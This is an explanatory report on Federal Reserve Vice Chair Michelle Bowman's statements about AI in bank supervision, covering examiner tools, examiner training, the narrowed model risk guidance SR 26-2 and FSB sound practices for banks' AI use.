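# Michelle Bowman on bank supervisors' own use of AI

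## Bank examination, Bowman's office and her earlier statements on technology

Michelle W. Bowman has been Vice Chair for Supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, since June 2025, which makes her the Fed's top bank regulator. She speaks often about artificial intelligence, mostly about how banks use it. She speaks less about its use by bank supervisors, which specialists call technology-enabled supervision, or "suptech". The two uses are easy to confuse because she sometimes covers both in the same speech.

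Bank supervision means examining and monitoring individual banks, for example to work out whether a bank's loans are as sound as its managers believe. It differs from regulation, which means writing the rules that apply to all banks, such as the minimum capital each must hold. The Fed shares this work with two other federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and with state authorities.

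At the end of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the Fed supervised eight very large US banking groups with $14.6 trillion of assets and 3,602 community banking organizations, each with less than $10 billion, that together held $3.0 trillion. Supervisors scale their work to a firm's size and complexity. They concentrate on capital, liquidity (ready cash and assets that a bank can quickly sell), governance and controls, and plans for an orderly failure at the largest firms, and on bad loans and operational trouble at community banks. Software that saves a few hours on each of several thousand small banks would therefore look quite different from software that helps a team keep up with one very large bank.

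### How an examination runs

Before examining a small-town bank with, say, $400 million of assets, examiners read earlier examiners' findings and the bank's quarterly financial filings, decide which parts of the business deserve attention, and send the bank a list of the documents they want. This stage is called planning and scoping. Software can already help by comparing the bank's filings with those of similar banks and flagging changes such as a sudden jump in construction lending. A language model could condense ten years of examination reports into a few pages.

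Examiners then review the bank's records. They read loan files, judge whether borrowers can repay, and classify the weak loans by how weak they are. They also check the bank's policies, board minutes and cash position. AI could pull the figures from each loan file, rank the files by apparent risk, or compare a policy manual with the applicable rules.

In the interview *A Message from Governor Bowman* (2021), Bowman said that the Fed had long done planning, scoping and loan review away from the bank, so examiners could adapt quickly when the pandemic kept them at home. She expected a hybrid approach in the future, but thought some presence at the bank was necessary for open conversation. Bankers had told her that they valued meeting examiners in person. Examiners also need to question managers closely about a particular borrower and about whether the cash-flow forecasts behind a loan are reasonable,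 and software can help them prepare for that conversation but is a poor substitute for it.

The examiners then discuss their conclusions with management and write them up. A formal finding that the bank must address is called a "matter requiring attention". The bank also receives a confidential rating, usually once a year for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones, according to another edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. AI could draft the text of a finding or show how examiners worded similar ones elsewhere. Deciding whether a weakness is serious enough to be a finding takes judgment, and the examiner has to be able to defend that decision to the bank.

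In the last stage, follow-up, the bank sends evidence that it has fixed the problem, and the examiners decide whether to close the matter. Software can track deadlines and check that the promised documents have arrived, but an examiner still has to confirm that the new control works.

The Fed has been building digital tools for parts of this process. Its *Annual Performance Report 2021* records the release of Supervision Central, which community and regional banks use to submit documents securely. According to the *Annual Performance Report 2023*, OASIS (One Agile Supervision Solution) began to do a similar job for larger firms in 2023, and the Fed moved about 1,500 users at large and foreign banks onto it, along with 400 at the very largest firms. The Fed presented both tools as ways to exchange examination documents, not as AI. They still matter for AI because a program that reads bank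 records needs those records in digital form and in one place.

### Examiners' AI and banks' AI

Suppose the small-town bank buys a model from an outside vendor to help decide who gets a loan. This is the bank's AI, and the examiner checks what data the vendor used, whether the model treats applicants lawfully, and whether anyone at the bank can tell when it goes wrong. The examiner may do all of this without using AI, and may also use AI to read the records of a bank that has none.

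The Federal Reserve's *Annual Performance Report 2022* records that the Fed launched training toolkits on AI and machine learning for examiners that year. The Fed put them on the portal of its program for supervising financial technology, next to a toolkit on cryptocurrency, which suggests that they were meant to help examiners understand what banks were doing. The training would also help an examiner judge the output of an AI tool, but it is not evidence that examiners had such tools.

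The same report mentions that the Fed itself planned to use AI to sort public comments on new rules under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law about banks' service to their local communities. This application would support the Fed's work on regulations rather than its examination of banks.

### Bowman's career and powers

Bowman was a vice president of Farmers & Drovers Bank in Council Grove, Kansas, and later the state's bank commissioner, before joining the Fed's Board of Governors in 2018. The Senate confirmed her as Vice Chair for Supervision on June 4, 2025, and she took the oath on June 9 for a term that runs to June 2029, according to regreport.info's *Bowman sworn in as Fed's top supervision official* (2025).

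Under the Federal Reserve Act, as amended in 2010, the Vice Chair for Supervision develops policy recommendations for the Board and oversees the Fed's supervision of financial firms. The job involves running a large staff. Bowman opened her first speech in the post, *Taking a fresh look at supervision and regulation* (2025), by describing how she would lead the Fed's Division of Supervision and Regulation. She can set the division's priorities and direct its work.

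Bowman cannot make rules by herself. The seven-seat Board votes on regulations and formal policy statements, and the Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors* lists the members' votes on each. The 12 regional Reserve Banks, not the Board, employ most examiners, and the Board delegates day-to-day supervision to those banks.

Under this division of powers, Bowman could probably tell her division to try out a program that summarizes loan files, or to change what examiners learn about machine learning. A binding rule on how banks use AI would probably need a vote. A large purchase of software for the Reserve Banks' examiners probably falls between the two, because the Board approves those banks' budgets. Guidance to examiners probably does too, because banks often treat it like a rule. In *Large Bank Supervision and Regulation* (2022), Bowman argued that supervision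 should never supersede rulemaking, and that banks should learn in advance what supervisors expect of them.

### The 2021 initiative

Bowman's current views on AI go back to two speeches she gave while still an ordinary governor. She made the link to the second speech herself by citing it in her April 2026 remarks, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published under the same title.

The first was *Creating a new model for the future of supervision*, which she gave by video on September 28, 2021, to a conference on community banking. The Fed had paused examinations at smaller banks in March 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed them remotely that June, and Bowman wanted to know which of the changes were worth keeping. She argued that technology, data analysis and the preferences of customers and workers were changing banks, so the Fed's supervisory workforce, processes and technology had to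 change with them. She announced an initiative to study what this meant for supervision across the Federal Reserve System and to look into technology that could make supervisors quicker and more efficient.

AI came up once, in the last of four questions that she said the Fed would have to ask itself. The first three were about changes to workforce, processes and technology, how to organize supervision across different groups of firms, and where the Fed's supervisors were inconsistent with one another. The fourth was whether innovations "such as artificial intelligence" should "be used to better accomplish supervision". She thus raised supervisors' own use of AI as a question rather than a plan. At least one press account, regreport.info's *Fed pursuing initiative on how changes in tech, analytics, customer preferences affect* (2021), missed this distinction and described the Fed as considering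 how AI "can be best used", as though it had already decided to use it.

Bowman was more definite about what should stay. She wanted examiners to keep living and working in the communities whose banks they supervise, because local knowledge helps them tailor examinations to each bank and its local industries. She also wanted the Fed to keep its direct contact with bankers outside examinations. One of her five principles for any new approach was that it must not add burdens, especially for banks with a traditional business model. She did not apply this principle to AI, but it would count against a tool that required small banks to supply a lot of new data.

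According to a footnote to the speech, the project covered examinations for safety and soundness and for consumer compliance, the identification of risks, and analysis. It excluded enforcement, policymaking and training, though Bowman later said a good deal about how supervisors learn.

Bowman promised to report on progress and give specific examples. American Banker's *Fed's supervisory approach should encourage bank innovation, Bowman says* described the project as an internal review to take place in 2022 and noted that she had offered few details. A year later, she spoke at the same conference about competition and bank mergers, in *The New Landscape for Banking Competition* (2022), but did not report on the review. She also did not mention it in her speech on large banks later that month, though the speech's stated subject was the future of supervision.

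The Fed's own reporting contains little about Bowman's initiative. Its performance report for 2022 has an item on developing a long-term strategy for supervision, to deal with rapid change in banking and finance. The only result listed there is that the Board met with the Reserve Banks and others to discuss the current state of supervision. The corresponding item in the following year's report records a program to improve the "speed, force, and agility" of supervision. Neither item names Bowman's initiative. The strategy may well have absorbed it, but this is an inference from the matching subject and dates.

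If it did, the purpose had changed by the end. Bowman had wanted supervisors to give banks more room to innovate. "Force" is a different aim, and it appeared the year Silicon Valley Bank failed and Michael Barr, then Vice Chair for Supervision, led a review of how the Fed had supervised the bank. No one seems to have published an answer to her question about AI.

### The November 2024 speech

Three years later she devoted a speech to AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2024), at a symposium in Washington on November 22. Nearly all of it concerns banks. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* described it as a call for regulators to give banks room to try new uses of AI, which fairly describes its emphasis.

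Her remarks on government's own use of AI take up about a paragraph. She said AI "has promise to improve public sector operations, including in regulatory agencies". Her example came from monetary policy, not bank examination. The Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed body that sets interest rates, relies on economic data that statisticians often revise after the committee has acted on them. Bowman suggested that AI might help check those data or provide additional data.

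She did not say how such a check would work, and its plausibility depends on that. Early employment figures, for instance, change partly because some employers respond late. A model could estimate the missing answers from other sources and flag a figure that looks too high, but its estimates could still differ from what the employers later report. The idea is much more plausible as a way to spot doubtful figures than as a way to get the final number early.

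Bowman had firmer evidence of another public agency getting results from AI. The US Treasury credited fraud-detection tools, including machine learning, with preventing or recovering more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, of which $1 billion came from identifying fraud with Treasury checks. But she cited these results to argue that regulators should let banks use such tools against the check fraud they face.

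She was vaguer about bank supervision. She said that in the long run AI could affect many aspects of the Fed's work, including its promotion of safe and sound banks, but she did not say whether she meant examiners using AI or examiners overseeing banks that use it widely.

Bowman was clearer about the need for expert staff. Her first principle was that regulators must understand AI before they decide whether to change their approach to it, and she said this begins with staff expertise. She took the point from the compliance plan for the Board's own uses of AI, which the Board had published two months earlier under a White House memorandum to federal agencies. But she applied it mainly to regulators' understanding of how banks' AI algorithms work and how they might affect banks and their customers. Regulators are often playing catch-up, she said, partly because so much AI development happens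 far outside banking. She also conceded that the Fed competes with private industry for a limited pool of talent and probably will continue to, but she proposed no remedy beyond making expertise a priority.

Her second principle was openness to AI, which she linked to "technology agnosticism". She meant that regulators should stop fixating on the technology and look at the risk of each use. That risk depends on the scope of the use, the consequences of failure, the underlying data, and whether the firm can manage it. In her account, an AI that summarizes a report for a human reader poses a modest risk, partly because the reader serves as a "reality check". An AI that influences who gets credit raises much harder legal questions. In her view, supervisors should apply only light scrutiny to uses like summarizing and save closer scrutiny for uses like credit decisions.

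All of this advice was about judging banks, but the reasoning could also apply to regulators. Bowman acknowledged that a definition of AI might need to cover "use by regulators in support of their mandates". On her test, a program that summarizes a bank's policy manual would rank low if the examiner could check the summary against the manual. A program that proposed the bank's rating would rank much higher, because a poor rating can hold up a bank's plans and the bank would want to know who or what had arrived at it.

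## What Bowman says about supervisors' AI tools and examiners' expertise

Bowman's statements on these subjects since June 2025 come from different speeches but form one argument. A bank can get into trouble faster than its supervisors find out, and better tools could shorten the delay. The tools help only if someone judges what the information means and acts on it. To do that at a bank that is adopting new technology, an examiner has to understand the technology, and Bowman thinks people learn this best by using it.

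### Tools for supervisors

On July 13, 2026, Bowman spoke about the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at a London conference of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The FSB is an international body that coordinates financial authorities, and Bowman chairs its committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. In *Modernizing Financial Regulation*, Bowman (2026) said the FSB had reviewed its members' efforts to update their rules and supervision, and had found similar aims in many places. Members wanted to keep up with emerging risks, match requirements to each bank's risk, cut unnecessary burden, enable responsible innovation and support growth. They also wanted to use "data and technology-enabled supervision", meaning supervisors' own tools.

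This is good evidence that many authorities are interested, but weaker evidence about the Fed. Bowman was describing what the members' efforts have in common, and the phrase could cover both a simple automatic check on quarterly filings and a language model that reads board minutes. When she described what the United States had done, she talked about capital rules, size thresholds, standards for examination findings, the Fed's newly published principles for supervision, and banks' adoption of AI, but gave no American example of a tool for examiners.

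She also said the FSB would publish a report of principles to guide its members for public consultation in the fall, then deliver it to the G20 group of large economies. She wanted the FSB to leave countries free to choose their own approaches. On that view, even if the FSB strongly endorsed supervisory technology, the Fed would still decide what to buy or build.

Bowman spoke more directly about the Fed's own use of AI on October 1, 2026, in a public conversation at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Josh Lipsky, who heads the council's work on international economics, asked whether people at the Fed were using AI, for instance in modeling and risk scenarios. Her answer is in the AI-generated transcript on the Atlantic Council's page *Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman on modernizing financial regulation* (2026). She credited Kevin Warsh, who had become the Fed's chairman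 a few months before, saying he had embraced AI and had an initiative that let everyone use it in "much more effective ways". She called AI "something that we're learning how to use" and added that almost everybody uses it at home.

Her answer confirms that the Fed uses AI internally. But she was talking about the whole institution, which employs economists, lawyers and payments specialists as well as supervisors, so her answer doesn't show that examiners use AI on bank records.

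Bowman's comparison with home use also leaves out the main difficulty for examiners, which is that loan files and bank ratings are confidential. An examiner can't paste a borrower's tax return into a public chatbot. The Fed would need a system that keeps the records under its own control and logs who looked at them. Bowman didn't describe one, though her whole answer took less than a minute. Most of what she said about AI that afternoon concerned banks, including how small banks' software suppliers could protect themselves against weaknesses that the most capable AI models might expose.

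On November 25, 2026, Bowman said in a pre-recorded video for a meeting of bank supervisors from across the Americas that new technology could give supervisors information more quickly and help them identify emerging risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026). She added that Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 had shown that more information alone could not replace judgment and timely action. Targeted News Service gives the meeting's location as Brasília, and Brazil's central bank was among the hosts.

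These tools could help supervisors spot problems sooner. Banks' quarterly filings generally arrive about a month after the quarter ends, so just before a new one comes in, supervisors' latest figures are about four months old. In that time, the small-town bank might start to depend on a handful of deposits far above the federal insurance limit, which are the ones depositors are most likely to withdraw in a panic. A weekly data feed would show the change within days, and a program could flag it for an examiner to ask about.

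Emerging risks are different because there may be no single examiner who can see them. If 30 banks in five states start lending against the same kind of half-empty office building, each loan may look tolerable by itself. Software that analyzes all the examination files is much more likely to detect the pattern.

Bowman's own career offers some support for her warning about judgment and action. At the Atlantic Council she recalled that when she was Kansas's bank commissioner, the state and the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City worked on a joint enforcement action against a bank. More than a year passed before the state saw a draft, and by then the bank had fixed the problems. She also said that she had asked how many committees the Fed's supervisors had and learned that there were more than 90 for about 4,000 staff, and that none of the committees felt it had the authority to decide anything.

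An AI tool could perhaps have written that Kansas draft in an afternoon, but the bank would have waited almost as long if the draft then had to pass through several committees. Bowman says much of the time goes to people waiting for someone else to decide, and a faster draft would not shorten that wait. This is a former commissioner's recollection of one case, but it explains why she talks about technology and clear responsibility together. On December 1 she told the House Financial Services Committee about a restructuring of the Fed's supervision. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) linked the restructuring to the failure to act in time at Silicon Valley Bank.

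The Brasília speech also called for rules that let banks adopt new technology while managing its risks, EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reported. This recommendation concerns banks' use of technology, and a regulator could accept it without buying software for examiners.

In London and at the Atlantic Council, Bowman named no AI tool for examiners and no budget or deadline for introducing one. She also named no safeguard, such as a rule on when an examiner must check the AI's output against the original document, and EconoTimes reported no safeguard from her Brasília speech. Her remark about judgment comes closest, since it implies that people should make the decisions, but it leaves open who would have to approve a finding drafted by a program. She has described a general aim but not yet a plan, which fits her description of the Fed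 as still learning.

### Learning by use

Bowman said more about the examiners themselves, and she made her main statement on their expertise on August 19, 2025, at the Wyoming Blockchain Symposium in Teton Village. Her audience worked on digital assets, and she was mostly thinking of blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. Her comments there about AI concerned banks, which she expected to use it to catch fraud, manage risk and serve customers. Her argument is therefore about examiners who oversee banks' technology, and it applies to examiners' own AI tools only by analogy.

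In *Embracing Innovation*, Bowman (2025) complained that bank regulators often look only at the risks of a new technology. She argued that much new technology comes from outside banking and can change the banking system whatever regulators do. If regulators keep banks from using it, she warned, customers will go elsewhere and banks will matter less to the economy. She concluded that examiners need to know enough to recognize a technology's benefits and to tell which of its risks a bank can manage. She wanted an examination workforce with "skills development and informed judgement".

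Her most concrete proposal was that the Fed consider letting staff hold very small amounts of cryptocurrency or other digital assets, so they would understand how owning and transferring them works. She granted that there was plenty to read on the subject, but said she wouldn't trust a ski instructor who had never put on skis, however many books and articles that person had read or written.

This argument has some merit. An examiner who buys $50 of a cryptocurrency and sends it to a colleague soon learns that losing a secret key can mean losing the money, that the fee may change from hour to hour, and that no bank can reverse a payment to the wrong address. That examiner will ask better questions of a bank that wants to hold cryptocurrency for its customers.

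An examiner would learn much less from the $50 about how the bank should guard the keys of 100,000 customers, or how many employees should have to approve a large transfer, which are the subjects of the examination. The skiing comparison is also a little loose, because an examiner's job is closer to inspecting the chairlift than to teaching the bank to ski. A season on the slopes is useful for that, but engineering is more useful. Her proposal makes most sense as a supplement to technical training.

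Learning by use is easier to arrange with AI because examiners don't have to own anything whose price might rise. An examiner can spend a few weeks with a language model and see it summarize a policy manual well one day and invent a clause the next. If Warsh's initiative reaches the examiners, it could give them this kind of experience as part of their ordinary work, which would help them check their own tools and question a bank about its models.

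### The conflict-of-interest objection

An examiner who owns cryptocurrency may profit from decisions about it. For example, an examiner who holds a token could push up its price by judging that a large bank may safely offer it to customers.

A US federal criminal statute bars employees of the Fed and the Reserve Banks from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Small holdings of publicly traded securities are exempt, but the US Office of Government Ethics advised in July 2022 that the exemption did not cover cryptocurrency. On that reading, an examiner who bought $50 of a token to learn about it might have to stay away from cases where that knowledge would help. The Fed also had its own reasons for caution, because two Reserve Bank presidents had stepped down in 2021 after disclosures about their trading. The Fed's 2022 rules prohibited senior officials from holding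 cryptocurrencies.

Bowman did not discuss conflicts of interest in the speech, but her limit to very small amounts may ease the concern. If a $50 holding doubles, the examiner gains $50, and hardly anyone would skew an examination for that. The limit does less to prevent the appearance of bias, because a bank unhappy with its rating could still point to the examiner's holdings, or to the lack of them. The Fed could avoid the problem by owning the digital wallets itself and having examiners practice with them, which would give staff nearly all of the experience without letting them profit.

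Bowman was also concerned about hiring, which Fed-owned wallets would not help. She said the Fed should consider whether its limits on staff investments were a barrier to recruiting and keeping examiners with the right expertise. They may well be, since a software engineer with ten years of savings in cryptocurrency might turn down a job that requires selling it. A small exemption of $50 or even $500 is easy to defend as a teaching aid, but it wouldn't change that engineer's mind. To attract such people, the Fed would have to permit much larger holdings, which would create a serious conflict of interest.

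Bowman asked the Fed to consider these changes. She did not announce any change to the rules in the speech.

### The end of the novel activities program

Four days before the Wyoming speech, the Fed announced that it would close its Novel Activities Supervision Program. According to American Banker, the Fed had launched the program two years earlier, mainly to monitor banks' adoption of cryptocurrency. The Fed said it was closing the program because it now better understood the uses and risks of the technologies involved. The program was meant to oversee banks' activities, not to give supervisors new tools.

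In Wyoming, Bowman presented the closure as a step toward the more skilled workforce she wanted. The Reserve Banks' examination staff would go back to monitoring these activities through the normal supervisory process.

The case for this is fairly strong. A team whose only job is to watch unusual activities has a reason to keep treating them as unusual. An examiner who already knows a bank's loans, cash and managers can better judge whether a small cryptocurrency business matters to the bank as a whole. Ordinary examiners who have to deal with the technology also have a reason to learn about it.

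The Fed could lose its specialists, or the benefit of having them together. An examiner learns which cryptocurrency custody controls tend to fail by reviewing them at 15 banks, not by seeing them once every three years. People with rare skills may also leave if their work becomes more general, and Bowman had conceded in November 2024 that the Fed competes with private firms for them.

The Fed's stated reason supports either side. If its understanding improved because of the program, the improvement will last only if the people who gained the knowledge stay and pass it on. Bowman said the activities would be "reintegrated" into the examination staff, which suggests she wanted to spread the knowledge rather than discard it. Whether that works depends on how many of the specialists stayed and whether an examiner in, say, Kansas City can still call one of them.

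The same choice is harder with AI. A bank's cryptocurrency business is usually a separate line that a separate team can examine. But a bank may use AI in its fraud department, call center and loan office, so a specialist unit would have to examine most of the bank to cover it all. General examiners would have to do much of the work and call on experts for the difficult models. Bowman's decision to rely on the ordinary examination staff therefore makes more sense for AI than it did for cryptocurrency, provided the staff get the training.

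### Examiner training

At the New England Economic Forum in January 2026, Bowman said the Fed would continue to focus on "strengthening examiner training and development", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Highlights Recent Regulatory Reforms and Monetary Policy Concerns*. Examiner training came last in a list that also included merger reviews, capital requirements and payments fraud.

The pledge does not mention AI and could refer to better training in almost any part of examiners' work. Examiners who are to concentrate on serious financial risks also need to read loan files well and question cash-flow forecasts. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that Bowman has a course on AI in mind. The Fed's AI toolkits for examiners predate her appointment.

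In Wyoming she said examiners could also learn from the industry. She invited developers to explain what problem a new product solves and how regulators should weigh its benefits against its risks. She also wanted banks to discuss new technology with their examiners early, in a relationship that was "collaborative rather than antagonistic". She says she learns this way herself. Bowman (2026), in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, told California bankers on January 7 that direct outreach had been the most effective way to understand their views.

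Developers usually know their products better than anyone else, but they also benefit if examiners think well of those products. A company that sells banks a model for approving loans will probably explain the model's successes more eagerly than its failures. Examiners who learn mainly from such companies could end up well informed about the products but too easily impressed by them.

Some independent practice would guard against this. For example, the Fed could give examiners an AI summary of a loan file with two planted errors, one in the borrower's income and one in the collateral's value, and see how many examiners catch both. An examiner who misses the errors is not ready to rely on an AI tool, and probably not ready to judge a bank that relies on one.

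## AI in Bowman's reform of bank regulation and supervision

The questions examiners ask about a bank's AI depend a good deal on what the Fed tells them to look for in general, and Bowman has been changing those instructions since she took office. Most of her reforms do not concern AI. Those that do are almost entirely about banks' use of AI rather than supervisors', and they tend to replace detailed written expectations with examiners' judgment.

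### The reform program

In her London speech of July 2026, Bowman set out four principles for modernizing regulation and supervision. Supervisors should put material financial risks first, meaning those that can impair a bank's viability and broader financial stability. They should tailor rules and examinations to each bank's risk and be open about what they expect and how they work. They should also anticipate emerging risks and promote responsible innovation, which in her view rules out overly prescriptive requirements.

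Bowman discusses AI under innovation, but her other principles affect it just as much. An examiner who concentrates on risks that could make a bank fail will spend little time on a chatbot that gives customers branch hours. Tailoring means that a small bank renting that chatbot should face fewer questions than a giant bank that builds its own systems. Transparency is harder to reconcile with her approach to innovation, because it calls for clear expectations in advance, while her approach calls for few detailed ones.

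In late October 2025, the Fed published its supervisory operating principles, which it had never before disclosed. They direct staff to find material financial risks and make banks fix them early. Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks*, told a banking conference in Atlanta on February 19 that examiners should ask "What vulnerabilities would lead to the failure of this institution?" and not just whether the bank has documented its policies. She said too many matters requiring attention dealt with gaps in paperwork or committee attendance. The Fed was reviewing all outstanding safety and soundness matters, and would downgrade those that fell short to "supervisory observations", which a bank does not have to formally remedy.

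In January Bowman told California bankers that focusing on material financial risk did not mean ignoring the rest of the supervisory program, and in Atlanta she said that cybersecurity "remains a top priority". The exception for cybersecurity matters for AI because several of her 2026 warnings about AI concerned hackers.

On October 6, 2026, Bowman announced a reorganization of the Fed's supervision. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that it would create five regions and put one regional leader in charge. The regions would follow state lines, unlike the 12 Reserve Bank districts, which split some states, such as Missouri. In testimony reported by EconoTimes, Bowman said she wanted better coordination with state supervisors, more consistent examinations, and leaders whose authority matches their accountability. *Supervisory Non-Alignment*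 (Peters, 2026) argued that she should go further. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* reported that Bowman had already planned changes to the Board's own supervision division, including fewer management layers and a new position for dealing with the industry.

The regional plan could help with a problem that AI creates, although none of these reforms is about AI. If 40 banks in a dozen states rent the same loan-screening model, examiners at several Reserve Banks may each form their own opinion of it. Five regional leaders could agree more easily than 12 Reserve Banks can.

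The program also includes new capital rules for large banks, which Bowman expects to finalize soon, and a proposal to adjust the Fed's own asset thresholds every five years for inflation and growth.

A smaller item on Bowman's agenda, reducing the data banks must submit, could affect supervisors' own AI tools. In the January speech she said that regulators often do not review this data, and that collecting less of it would ease the burden on community banks. But software can read forms that examiners have no time for, so a tool for spotting emerging risks might need some of the data that looks useless today. Bowman wants a review of each data collection rather than a blanket cut, so regulators could consider this use before dropping a form.

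### The model risk guidance

The Fed took its most important measure on banks' AI on April 17, 2026, when it amended its guidance on model risk management together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC. The new version, SR 26-2, does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or other content, or to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

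Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The Fed and the Comptroller wrote the earlier guidance in 2011 for methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as a model that estimates a bank's mortgage losses from borrowers' incomes, house prices and unemployment. The agencies expected the bank to test such a model before using it, have someone other than the developers challenge its assumptions, and keep comparing its estimates with what happened.

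In the speech she published on May 1, Bowman said the revised guidance "now applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications". The mortgage model is clearly still covered. A machine-learning program that scores card payments for likely fraud probably is too, since the bank can check its scores against later fraud reports. Bowman did not say where basic AI ends, and some systems will be hard to classify. For example, a language model might read an applicant's bank statements and pass an income figure to a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, but it may not cover the language model's reading of the statements, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

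She justified the change by saying that supervisors had gradually expanded the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it "in unintended ways". She gave no example, but a supervisor could, for instance, ask a bank to apply the validation used for loan-loss forecasting models to a chatbot that helps staff write emails. Because there is no later outcome to compare an email with, the bank would produce a long report that did little to show whether the chatbot was safe.

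The excluded systems still fall under supervision. Bowman expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support their adoption, and she noted that banks rely on their existing risk frameworks. These would normally include controls on customer data, access to systems, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The law also requires a bank that turns down a loan to be able to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a clerk or a language model recommended the refusal.

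In practice, then, the bank chooses the controls for a generative system and the examiner decides whether it chose well.

### Outside vendors and the FSB's sound practices

Small banks buy much of their technology from outside suppliers, so the guidance on vendors may matter more to them than the guidance on models. Bowman said in the same speech that the vendor guidance had long been vague in its scope and application, and that the Fed was working to update and simplify it so that it would not be a barrier to banks that want to use new tools.

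Small banks may want more than simplicity. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reported that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk of relying on vendors for AI. A $400 million bank has little power to make a large software company explain how it tests a model. With a published standard, the bank could ask for specific test results and cite its regulator if the vendor refused. A rewrite that dropped vague duties for banks but specified what vendors should hand over could satisfy both Bowman and these executives, while merely shortening the text would leave small banks with less bargaining power.

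Banks can also look to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where Bowman started work on sound practices for adopting AI. The FSB published a consultation report in June 2026, somewhat earlier than she had predicted in April. The report deals with AI at financial institutions and is separate from the FSB's report on principles for modernizing regulation.

Bowman (2026) presented the report at an online event on July 7, in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*. The report contains case studies of the governance and controls that firms already use, and she stressed that these were not the only responsible approaches. A bank should be specific about what it uses AI for and whether that use is material to its business or its legal obligations, and the answer should determine how strong the controls are. As in 2024, she wanted "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch"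 for lower-risk uses, and she said small banks with simple uses should not have to copy what large ones do.

She asked the public to say where the practices were too prescriptive and where they missed material risks. The comment period ran to July 22, and she said the final report would go to the US presidency of the G20 later in the year. Even the final version would only be advice, so an examiner could borrow ideas from the case studies but would have no grounds to cite a US bank just for doing things differently.

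### Restraint for supervisors, duties for banks

A week later, on July 14, Bowman (2026) made her plainest request for restraint in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*. She said supervisors should set clear expectations and "not micromanage individual business decisions", because a bank's managers know their customers and their appetite for risk better than the Fed does.

Her main example was credit, where AI could help lenders use more kinds of data to assess people with little or no credit history. A lender might approve a loan it would otherwise refuse if it could see two years of steady pay and rent payments in the bank account of someone who has never had a credit card. But Bowman repeated her 2024 warning about the legal difficulties of such uses, and she told banks to add controls suited to the risks of each application. The restraint she wants therefore applies mostly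 to whether and when a bank adopts AI, and she expects more of the bank once a system affects who gets a loan.

She also expects more on cybersecurity. Much of the speech she published in May dealt with Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds weaknesses in software. Banks can use such a model to find and repair their own flaws, but criminals can also use it to find a way in. Bowman said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, had called in the largest banks in April to discuss the model, and that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to it.

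Bowman (2026), in *Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*, returned to the subject on September 29 at a workshop for community banks. According to 鲍, in *美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存，美联储敦促加强系统安全防护*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, her advice was fairly basic. Banks should keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, use login checks that resist phishing, control access, and find and patch weaknesses. These steps are sensible even against very advanced attackers, because a bank won't patch an old server it has forgotten about, and AI makes it more likely that someone else will find it.

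She wanted bank boards and senior managers to take an active part in this work, but Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that she also wanted oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity. She acknowledged that the preparation could heavily burden community banks, and said this was why the Fed kept adapting its examinations of their information technology.

Supervisors have shown some restraint on cybersecurity too. Wallstreetcn cited an earlier Bloomberg report that regulators had paused some cyber-related examinations to give banks time to deal with threats that the newest AI models had exposed. A pause of a few weeks is reasonable, since the employees who answer examiners' questions are often the ones who install security patches. A long pause would be risky, because supervisors would know less about banks' defenses while attackers were getting better.

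Bowman's transparency principle could help banks learn about software flaws sooner. In January she said that banks may be unable to share useful information about fraud and cyber risks because it counts as confidential supervisory information, which they can face criminal penalties for disclosing. She wants to allow more sharing. If an examiner finds a flaw in a widely used program, other banks would benefit greatly from hearing about it that week.

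### The case against excluding generative AI

The exclusion in SR 26-2 is a problem because the agencies' most detailed expectations now apply to the models that banks understand best. The guidance covers testing, independent challenge and monitoring for a mortgage-loss model with a dozen inputs, but not for an AI agent that reads customers' emails, changes their addresses and starts payments, even though the agent can fail in more ways and is harder to test.

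Ni reported a wish for vendor standards, which suggests that some bankers would like more guidance. The contrast with Europe suggests the same. In May 2026 the European Central Bank told banks to fix technology weaknesses faster because of AI, while US regulators had "set no formal expectations", according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Both examples concern vendors or cybersecurity rather than model guidance itself, so they support the objection only indirectly.

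Bowman replies that new and fast-changing technology may need a different approach, and that existing risk management covers it in the meantime. A breach at one bank offers some support for this. Pape (2026) reported in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee uploaded customer data to an AI app the bank had not authorized. The bank said it reached the vendor before a model could train on the data. Model validation would not have prevented the breach, because the bank didn't know anyone was using the app, but controls on data and staff access might have.

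Her reply is convincing about the old guidance, which was a poor fit for much generative AI, but less so as a reason to have no specific guidance at all. It's still a good idea to test an AI agent before use and have an independent person challenge it, even if the tests look different. The agencies also made the exclusion before they had anything to replace the old guidance for these systems. The FSB's consultation report came two months later, and the Fed was still revising the vendor guidance.

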